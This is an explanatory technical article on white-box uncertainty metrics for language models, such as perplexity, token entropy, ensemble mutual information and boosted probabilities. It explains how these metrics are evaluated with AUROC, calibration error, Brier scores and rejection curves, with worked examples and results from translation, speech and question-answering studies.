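# White-box uncertainty metrics for language models as signals of correctness

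## What the metrics read and how they are tested

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and their answers can be fluent and specific but false. White-box uncertainty metrics are meant to flag such answers using numbers from inside the model, either the probabilities it computes as it writes or the internal activity that produces them. Each metric gives a single score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system with a reliable score could use it to decide when to decline to answer, pass the question to a person, or look up the information first.

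Before chatbots, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation wanted uncertainty scores to show which transcripts and translations a human should check. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) described a way of testing such scores that is still in use. Most later work concerns question answering, where errors are easier to define.

### From logits to text

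A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it takes the text so far and computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which most white-box metrics are computed from. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

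The shape of the distribution varies a lot between positions. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, while after "She walked into the" it is spread over many. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that in some contexts tens or hundreds of continuations are reasonable. A flat distribution at one position therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks knowledge.

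There are several ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest one, which *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes as a common approximation to the likeliest whole text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, $T$, reshapes the distribution before the draw:

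$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues found that plain sampling from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produced incoherent text, which they blamed on the tens of thousands of improbable tokens. They proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The older top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

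Log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) are conventionally computed at temperature 1, so the sampling temperature affects which answer the model gives but not the score of a given answer. Temperature does affect metrics that compare several sampled answers. Near temperature zero the samples all agree, so such a metric would indicate certainty about every question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 to compute the uncertainty, and one more at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's actual answer. They therefore measured uncertainty for the question as a whole but judged correctness only on the low-temperature answer.

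### What a user can see

A user who has only the text can do little more than compare several answers with each other or ask the model how sure it is, and methods that do this are called black-box. Other metrics use token probabilities, but they differ in how many they need. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) separates scores that use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer from scores that require the complete distribution over possible next tokens. Token entropy, which measures how spread out that distribution is at one position, belongs to the second group. Metrics can also use the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each token on the way to the logits, and the attention weights, which set how much each token's computation draws on each earlier token. Reading these generally requires running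 a copy of the model.

Papers define "white-box" differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves the term for access to the model's internal representations, attention weights or parameters, and adds a middle "gray-box" level for limited signals beyond the text. The more common division, used in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), has two classes, where a white-box metric is any score that needs token probabilities, hidden states or attention weights as well as the text.

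The simplest white-box scores do arithmetic on probabilities the model has already computed, so they add nothing to the computation needed to generate the answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) notes. But those probabilities can be hard to get, because most people reach a large model through an API, an interface to a model on the provider's machines, and the provider decides what it returns. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option to return the log-probability of each token written, plus those of up to five likely alternatives. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. That is enough to compute a likelihood score, but only to approximate token entropy.

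Evidence on whether some newer commercial models return logprobs is limited and comes from users' complaints. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no logprobs, although the older 2.5 Flash does. On OpenAI's forum, a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* states that no reasoning model (one that writes out long working before its answer) has ever offered them. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, partly contradicts this. One user had been getting logprobs from GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, until requests began to fail. Another got them from the GPT-5.4 series for the tokens written but not for the alternatives.

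The log-probabilities that an API does return also vary slightly between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log-probability of a given next token fluctuated around its average. They attribute this to other users' requests in the same batch and to requests running on different hardware. Two answers with nearly equal scores could therefore swap ranks from one day to the next.

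Models with public weights avoid most of this. They also let researchers compute white-box scores for text long after it was written. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) wanted to score answers that human annotators had already checked, but nobody had stored the probabilities. So they fed each answer back through the model that had written it and recorded the probability of every token. This restricted the study to Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. Much of the evidence on white-box metrics has the same limitation, since researchers can only examine the internals of models they have access to.

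### The hypothesis, and three things it runs together

All these scores rest on the hypothesis that a model spreads its probability over alternatives when it does not know the answer. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with the question of what the cancer drug Sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They call a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily between runs a confabulation. If the last letter is close to a coin toss, the next-token distribution at that point is split between C and D, and a score can detect this.

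Predicting text does not guarantee that this will work in general. A model that has absorbed a common misconception can put nearly all its probability on the wrong answer, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such consistent errors. Probability can also spread harmlessly when one answer can be worded in many ways or a question has several good answers. Malinin and Gales call uncertainty that is intrinsic to the task "data uncertainty" and uncertainty from the model's lack of understanding "knowledge uncertainty"; others use "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split is a modelling convention and that the same variability can be classified as either type, depending on the class of model.

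Uncertainty, correctness and faithfulness are different properties, though papers often treat them as one. Uncertainty is a property of the model's distribution. An answer is correct if it is true, and faithful if it agrees with the source text the model was supposed to use. If a user asks for a summary of an article that gets the year of a treaty wrong, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful but incorrect, and correcting the year would make it unfaithful. The model might have put a probability of 0.99 on the year in either case.

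The word "hallucination" covers both sorts of failure, which makes results hard to compare. In RAGTruth, one of the datasets Agnimo and colleagues use, annotators mark any passage that the supplied text does not support, even if it is true. Another of their tests asks about things that do not exist and counts an answer as good if the model declines to answer as though they did. Agnimo and colleagues object that the link between uncertainty and hallucination is "often taken for granted". Across their four tests, the link varied widely and was often weak.

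### Marking the answers

Researchers test a score by asking the model questions with known answers, marking each reply right or wrong, and checking whether the wrong replies have higher uncertainty. Marking the replies is not always straightforward.

The strictest rule, exact match, requires the reply to be the same string as the reference answer, usually after some tidying of capitals and punctuation. It marks "October 1, 1998" wrong if the reference is "1 October 1998". A looser rule measures shared words with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply). Farquhar and colleagues mark a short answer right when F1 exceeds 0.5.

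That rule can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones. "1 October 1989" shares two of its three words with "1 October 1998", so its F1 is 0.67 and it passes. The same paper includes the question of which country has fado as its national music, with the reference answer "Portugal". The reply "Fado is the national music of Portugal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/7 when every word is counted, so its F1 is 0.25 and it fails.

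Farquhar and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to judge full-sentence answers. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, asked whether the two answers meant the same thing, and checked a sample of its judgments against human ones. Using a model as the judge is now common. Agnimo and colleagues use Llama 3.1 70B to judge answers to their short factual questions, and exclude replies in which the tested model declined to answer.

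Longer outputs can be partly correct. For encyclopedia-style answers, Agnimo and colleagues split each text into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia. They grade the text from 0 to 1 by combining the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to a quota of 32. Where a test needs a plain right or wrong, they count any grade below 0.5 as an error. All of these labels are approximations, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examines how they affect the apparent quality of the metrics.

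### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A small case can be done by hand. Say three right answers have uncertainty 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.4 and 0.9. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 is above all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.4 is above 0.1 and 0.3 but below 0.6. Five pairs of six are in order, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

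AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all five, or multiplying them by a thousand, leaves it at 0.83. This is convenient because many uncertainty scores have no natural scale. It also means that AUROC doesn't show the error rate at a particular score, so an uncertainty of 0.4 might go with an error rate of 4% or 90%.

AUROC also does not depend on how common errors are, so it can make a metric look more useful than it is when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold catches 8 of them but also flags a tenth of the correct answers. Of the 107 answers flagged, 99 are correct. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A useless score has an AUPRC equal to the share of errors in the data.

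Calibration concerns the numbers themselves, and it requires a score in the form of a probability. A model is calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. Ten answers at 90% confidence of which only six are right show a gap of 0.3. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

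$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Calibration and discrimination can each be present without the other. A model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help find the errors. If a model is wrong half the time, and gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is very poor.

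ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg also mention. If we add ten answers at 50% confidence, nine of them right, to the ten answers above and put each group in its own bin, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.4, and the ECE is 0.35. If all twenty answers share one bin, the average confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.05.

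The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The ten answers at 90% confidence, six of them right, score (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. At 60% confidence, the same ten would score 0.24. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means the expected score is best when the reported confidence equals the true probability. It also improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it combines the two properties that AUROC and ECE measure separately.

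### Rejecting the doubtful answers

The last group of measures simulates a system that uses the scores to withhold its most uncertain answers. The tester records how accurate the remaining answers are. A rejection curve plots that accuracy against the share of answers withheld. The table shows this calculation for the same five answers as before. Its "oracle" is an ideal score that removes every wrong answer before any correct one.

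| Answers kept | Accuracy, ordered by the score | Accuracy, oracle | Expected accuracy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The area under this curve is the AURAC, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced. With five answers, the average of the column, 0.80, is an estimate of it. The AURAC is easy to interpret but depends heavily on the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time gets an AURAC of about 0.95 even if its uncertainty scores are random.

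The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible improvement over random rejection that the score achieves. For the five answers it is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75. A PRR of 1 means the score matches the oracle, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to reject the good answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR as its main measure because it is less sensitive to the balance of right and wrong answers in a dataset.

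PRR is calculated in more than one way. Malinin and Gales keep the rejected items in the set, assume a human answers them correctly, and plot the remaining error over the whole set. On the same five answers, that version gives 0.67. With right-or-wrong labels it always equals twice the AUROC minus one, so it adds no information to the AUROC. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes the area only over the first half of the rejections, on the ground that few real systems could refuse more than half of their questions. PRR values from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

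Unlike AUROC, PRR works with graded quality, so it suits translation and summaries, where few outputs are simply right or wrong. The shape of the rejection curve then depends on how the grades are distributed. In the speech data of Malinin and Gales, most transcripts were nearly perfect and a few bad ones contained much of the error, so an ideal score could cut the average error quickly by rejecting those few. In their translation data, the error was spread over almost every sentence, so even an ideal score did little better than random rejection.

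## Perplexity and token likelihoods, up to 2021

### A measure from speech recognition

Perplexity, the oldest of the likelihood scores, began as a measure of how hard a speech recognition task is. It measures the effective number of choices a recogniser has for the next word. Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues (1977), in *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*, argued that vocabulary size is an inadequate measure of difficulty, because a task with a thousand-word vocabulary is easy if only five words can follow any given word. The perplexity of that task is 5 if the five candidates are always equally likely, and the perplexity of a string of random digits is 10.

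When the candidates are not equally likely, perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the words that occurred. For example, if a text has two words with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the product of the probabilities is 1/16, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4. The model predicted the text about as well as if it had faced four equally likely words each time.

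Researchers later adopted perplexity to evaluate language models. They test a model on human-written text outside its training data, and a lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. They use the same text for every model, and it usually has many thousands of words, so no single word affects the result much.

Uncertainty scores are instead used to compare different answers from the same model. The model also wrote these answers, mostly from tokens it gave a high probability, so their perplexity tends to be low whether or not they are true. Answers range from one token to several hundred, and a single token can determine whether an answer is right. These differences cause most of the difficulties with likelihood scores.

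### Scores from a single pass

Suppose an answer $y$ to a question $x$ has $L$ tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the question and the earlier tokens. The sequence log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t$$

Dividing the sum by $L$ gives the length-normalised version. Perplexity is the exponential of its negative:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t\right)$$

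A perplexity of 1 means that every token had probability 1. The length-normalised log-likelihood, the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the perplexity are simple functions of one another, so they always rank answers in the same order, although papers sometimes list them as separate metrics. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested all three on mathematics problems, and their AUROCs agreed to four decimal places in every case.

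Other scores use the distribution over possible next tokens. If $P_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the token entropy there is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P_t(v)\,\log P_t(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 4.6 for a hundred. The table gives the remaining single-pass scores, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two most likely tokens at a position.

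| Score | Formula | Sign of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | low value |
| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H_t$ | high value |
| Maximum token entropy | $\max_t H_t$ | high value |
| Margin at a position | $P_t(v_1) - P_t(v_2)$ | low value |
| Pointwise mutual information | $\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$ | low value |

Entropy and likelihood differ in whether the chosen token matters. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another. The entropy is 0.33 whichever one the software picks. The negative log-probability is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one. (Weighted by how often each would occur, those two numbers average 0.33, which is why entropy is also called the expected negative log-probability.)

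The margin between the top two tokens can rank distributions differently from both the top token's likelihood and entropy. For example, two distributions might both give the top token a probability of 0.50. In the first, the other two tokens have 0.45 and 0.05, while in the second, five hundred others have 0.001 each. The first is more uncertain by margin (0.05 against about 0.50), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (3.80 against 0.86 nats). For a factual question, two names with nearly equal probability are arguably the more worrying pattern, but entropy is larger when many tokens each have a little probability.

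Entropy computed from only the 20 most likely tokens, the most that commercial interfaces return, seems to work about as well as entropy computed from the full vocabulary. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recomputed their entropy statistics over the full vocabulary for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the AUROC of the mean and maximum entropy changed by less than 0.01.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the model's probability for the answer given the question with its probability for the same answer without the question. A stock phrase such as "It depends" is fairly likely in many contexts, so it gets a low PMI even if its likelihood is high. PMI requires a second run of the model, and the result depends on what text, if any, replaces the question.

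### Length and dilution

An example shows how much the choice of score matters. When asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", a single token with probability 0.6, or "The capital of France is Paris", six tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97.

| Score | "Paris" | Six-token sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.60 | 0.30 |
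| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.27 |

The short answer scores as more certain by sequence probability and by lowest token probability, while the long answer scores as more certain by perplexity, even though both make the same claim. The long answer loses most of its probability on its first word, because the model could also have opened with "Paris". Later in the sentence, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the word that answers the question, but none of the three scores isolates that probability.

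The usual argument for length normalisation is that every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below one. A hundred tokens at 0.97 each have a joint probability of 0.048, slightly less than one token at 0.05. A long answer can therefore have as low a probability as a wild guess, even if each of its tokens is highly probable. Malinin and Gales make the same point about entropy, which can be higher for long outputs simply because they are long. They report that earlier translation studies had normalised inconsistently and that normalisation was important to their own results.

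One objection to perplexity is that averaging hides errors. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens, nineteen with probability 0.99 and one, the name that decides whether the answer is true, with probability 0.05. Its perplexity is 1.17. A twenty-token answer with every token at 0.85 has almost the same perplexity, 1.18, but no such weak point. If the doubtful name appears among 99 tokens at 0.99 instead of nineteen, the perplexity falls to 1.04. The lowest token probability is 0.05 in both answers with the doubtful name, so it does reveal the problem. But a single unusual word choice can also lower it, as with the opening "The" in the sentence about Paris.

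Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) found a real case of dilution in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*. Human raters gave two machine translations from Estonian 62 and 1 out of 100, but the translation rated 1 had a slightly better average log-probability (−0.48 versus −0.50) and perplexity (1.62 versus 1.65). Its token probabilities varied widely. They were very high for common function words and low for the words that carried the meaning.

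The summed likelihood can also work better than the mean when length is itself informative. On three sets of mathematics problems and eight models, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report a higher AUROC for the sum than for the mean in all 24 combinations. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the MATH problem set, where the sum reached 0.91 and the mean 0.41, which is worse than guessing. These answers include long working, and a model may write more of it when it has difficulty with a problem. On chat conversations, the mean did better for some models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the mean had a correlation of 0.90 with a judge model's scores across task categories, compared with 0.20 for the sum. Neither version is safe to use without checking it on the task, and that check can mislead if the marking also favours answers of a certain length.

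### Human ratings of translations

In machine translation, "quality estimation" means predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation to compare it with. The best estimators in 2020 were separate networks trained on translations that people had rated. Such ratings exist for few languages, so Fomicheva and colleagues examined how well the translation model's own probabilities could predict quality.

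They used six language pairs with very different amounts of training data, from 23.7 million sentence pairs for English–German down to 564,000 for Nepali–English. The test set had a thousand Wikipedia sentences for each pair. Six professional translators rated every translation from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings after adjusting for how strict each rater was. The table gives each indicator's correlation with those ratings (Pearson's $r$, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). A positive number means the indicator works in the expected direction.

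| Indicator | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-likelihood | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Spread of token log-probabilities | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
| Log-likelihood averaged over dropout runs | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
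| Similarity of translations from dropout runs | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| Attention entropy, averaged | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| Best trained estimator | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Log-likelihood alone is quite informative, and entropy beats it only for the two language pairs with the least training data. The standard deviation of token log-probabilities within a sentence, intended to capture fluctuations like those in the bad Estonian translation, helps most where log-likelihood is weakest.

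The largest improvement came from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, here 30%. Fomicheva and colleagues left it on after training and ran each finished translation through the model 30 times, so each run used a slightly different network. Averaging the log-likelihood over the runs raised the correlation for all six language pairs, by between 0.05 and 0.16, and ten runs would have been nearly enough. The variance of the 30 values had a much weaker correlation than their average, at 0.356 against 0.642 for Estonian. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this to the variance not reflecting how probable the translation was.

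A second use of dropout was to generate several translations of the same sentence and measure how similar they were. One Estonian sentence says that people fish Nile perch and kapenta from Lake Tanganyika. The model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". With dropout on, it produced versions with a silver bullet, a carpenter and a coffin. For a sentence it translated well, the versions were close paraphrases of each other. Similarity was the best indicator for the two language pairs with the least training data, where it also beat the trained estimator. However, it requires generating 30 new translations instead of rescoring one.

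Attention weights were the weakest source. A Transformer, the network design used in these systems and in today's language models, computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, in units called heads. The best single head reached 0.636 for Romanian, but identifying that head required human ratings, which the method was meant to avoid.

All the indicators did badly for English–German and English–Chinese, the two pairs with the most training data. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this to the small variation in quality. The middle half of the English–German ratings spanned only 12 points (80.7 to 92.7), while two raters' scores for the same sentence differed by 13.7 points on average. Averaging several raters reduces that noise but still left little difference to predict. The trained estimator also dropped, to 0.273 and 0.371, which suggests that the problem was in the data as well as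 in the probabilities. But narrow variation can't be the full explanation, because the correlations for Nepali were about twice as high as those for Chinese, although its ratings were only slightly more spread out.

Some smaller experiments on Estonian found that better translation systems don't always have more informative probabilities. Translations made by random sampling had an average rating of 42, compared with 59 for the standard search method, but their likelihoods correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.533 compared with 0.482). When a system was trained for 60 passes over the data, translation quality levelled off while the correlation between probability and quality fell. The researchers' explanation is that once a model gets most training examples right, it can lower its training error further only by becoming more confident.

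The plain log-likelihood also barely dropped on sentences unlike the training data, averaging −0.445 compared with −0.440 on sentences like it. The dropout version fell more, from −0.592 to −0.685.

### Entropy over whole outputs

The entropy of a single position describes the next token only. Malinin and Gales wanted the uncertainty about the whole output, which is the entropy of the distribution over all possible answers (now usually called predictive entropy):

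$$H[P(y \mid x)] = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, as in their translation systems, there are about $10^{92}$ possible outputs of twenty tokens. They therefore estimated it from a small number $S$ of outputs, in two ways. One averages the length-normalised negative log-likelihoods of the sampled outputs:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{seq}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L_s}\log P(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

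The other uses the chain rule of entropy, by which the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the expected entropies at each position. It averages the token entropies along each sampled output:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{chain}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L_s}\sum_{t=1}^{L_s} H_t^{(s)}$$

Without the division by length, both estimates would approach the true entropy as the number of samples grows. Dividing by $L_s$ gives the uncertainty per token, which makes long and short outputs comparable. The chain-rule estimate varies less when the sample is small, because it accounts for every possible next token at each position. The sequence estimate is noisier and depends more on the particular outputs sampled.

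With a single output, the two estimates reduce to the logarithm of perplexity and the mean token entropy. Malinin and Gales used this single-output form to detect errors, so their experiment also compares likelihood with entropy.

They also separated data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained in the same way from different random starting points. Every member should spread its probability over the answers when a question has several good ones, but the members should disagree when they have not learned the answer. Mutual information measures this disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

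Suppose a two-member ensemble assigns probabilities to two candidate words. If both members give each word 0.5, the averaged prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty is data uncertainty. If one member gives the words 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the average is still 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.69. But each member's entropy is only 0.06, so the mutual information is 0.64.

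For whole outputs, an exact estimate of mutual information requires separate samples from every ensemble member. Malinin and Gales proposed a variant, reverse mutual information, that needs only outputs from the combined ensemble. It measures how far each member's distribution is from the average distribution, with the expectation taken over the ensemble's outputs instead of the member's.

They trained six speech recognition models and ten translation models for each of two language pairs. The table shows how well three of the measures detected bad outputs, measured by prediction–rejection ratio.

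| Test data | Sequence log-likelihood per token | Mean token entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Harder read speech | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Recorded meetings | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| English–German translation | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| English–French translation | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Malinin and Gales found that the likelihood of the output itself was consistently the best measure for finding errors. They explain that entropy includes the probabilities of tokens the model did not write, which are a poor indicator of the quality of the tokens it did write. The gap between likelihood and entropy is larger in translation, where there are more valid alternatives. They caution that they graded translations by word overlap with one reference, so a good translation in different words counted as an error.

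The results were different for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where measures of disagreement between ensemble members did better than entropy. AUROC measured how reliably uncertainty was higher for unusual inputs than for normal ones. On English sentences with the tokens in random order, the translation ensemble's entropy scored about 0.83 and the measures of disagreement about 0.97. The clearest case was a system for translating from English that received French or German sentences, which it often copied to the output with high confidence. Its entropy was therefore lower than for ordinary English, and the AUROC was 0.27 at best for French, far below chance. Reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement, reached 0.80 for French and 0.89 for German, because the members still differed in the probabilities they gave to the copied text.

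Measuring word overlap between the members' translations, much as Fomicheva and colleagues had done with dropout, gave only 0.47 for French. In speech recognition, all but a few of the measures separated French speech from English almost perfectly.

Likelihood is therefore the natural choice for catching wrong outputs, and disagreement between models for catching inputs outside the training data. Language model researchers mostly kept likelihood and dropped disagreement, largely because training several models is expensive. Training the speech models took eight days on eight GPUs, and Malinin and Gales estimated that four to six translation models, or two or three speech models, would give most of the gain in accuracy. Few organisations can afford to train one large language model, let alone three. Leaving dropout on when the model generates answers avoids the extra training, but it requires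 access to the weights and several runs per answer, and many large models were trained without dropout.

Researchers commonly sample several answers from one model instead of comparing several models. This estimates predictive entropy, but it lacks the comparison between models that was used to separate knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty.

### Valid wordings that compete

Without an ensemble, a low probability can mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that several good wordings split the probability. In the example about the capital of France, the answer "Paris" has probability 0.6 and the full-sentence answer has 0.24. The model's probability of giving the right capital is at least their sum, 0.84, which is well above either answer's own probability.

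In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues named the effect in which strings with the same meaning compete for a language model's probability. They studied multiple-choice questions, which researchers often score by computing the probability of each option as a continuation and choosing the highest. But the model spreads its probability over every possible string, not only the listed options. If "computer" is a listed answer and "PC" is not, "PC" still takes some of the probability of "computer", though it means the same thing. An option with many synonyms can therefore lose to a worse option with few.

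They used a form of PMI, dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt for the same kind of task, so that rarely used wordings were no longer at a disadvantage. This improved accuracy on a range of tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The correction is for choosing between listed options and does not add up the probabilities of different wordings of a free answer. Semantic entropy later did that by grouping sampled answers that share a meaning.

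Valid continuations also compete for probability at each token. If four next tokens are equally good, the model cannot give each of them a probability above 0.25. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, examined this with Whisper, an OpenAI model that can transcribe speech or translate it into English. Nearly all the chosen tokens had probabilities close to 1 in transcription, while the probabilities were much more spread out in translation. Human annotators confirmed that there was usually one valid next token in transcription and more than one in translation.

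One Vietnamese recording mentioned elephants and giraffes. After "Some animals", Whisper split its probability among a comma, "like" and "such as", all of which were acceptable. Later it wrote "raccoons" instead of "giraffes", also with low probability. Both positions lower a likelihood score, though only the second contains an error.

Their correction, boosted model probability, tries to recognise the harmless case from the shape of the distribution. It works as follows:

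1. Sort the next-token probabilities from highest to lowest.
2. Find the last place where the probability drops sharply from one token to the next. A drop counts as sharp if it is more than 30% of the higher probability and also more than 0.005.
3. Treat all tokens above that place as a dominant group. If the chosen token is in the group, its score is the group's total probability. Otherwise it keeps its own probability.
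4. Average the token scores over the answer.

For the question about France, the method groups "Paris" (0.6) with "The" (0.3), provided the remaining 0.1 is spread over tokens with tiny probabilities. Each then scores 0.9 as a first token. The one-word answer now scores 0.90 and the six-token sentence 0.95, so the two scores are close, as they should be.

Dinh and Niehues tested the score on translation, summarisation and question answering in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Its average correlation with quality was 0.268, against 0.208 for entropy and 0.083 for raw probability. It did best in translation, where the correlation was at least 0.24 in every setting. In summarisation and question answering, the correlations for all the scores were often close to zero. Most of the quality grades came from other models, and Dinh and Niehues suggest that the automatic grades for these last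 two tasks may not be good enough to compare the methods.

The gain over raw probability probably overstates the effect of boosting. In an earlier version of the paper, Dinh and Niehues define the raw baseline as the product of the token probabilities, and the baseline's speech translation figures are the same in both versions. Boosted probability is an average per token, so part of the improvement may come from length normalisation. A test on single words, in which the scores had to predict which words human annotators had marked as bad, avoids this problem. Boosting raised the correlation from 0.159 to 0.189 when the original translation models did the scoring, and the improvement was similarly small with two other scoring models. A trained estimator reached 0.239.

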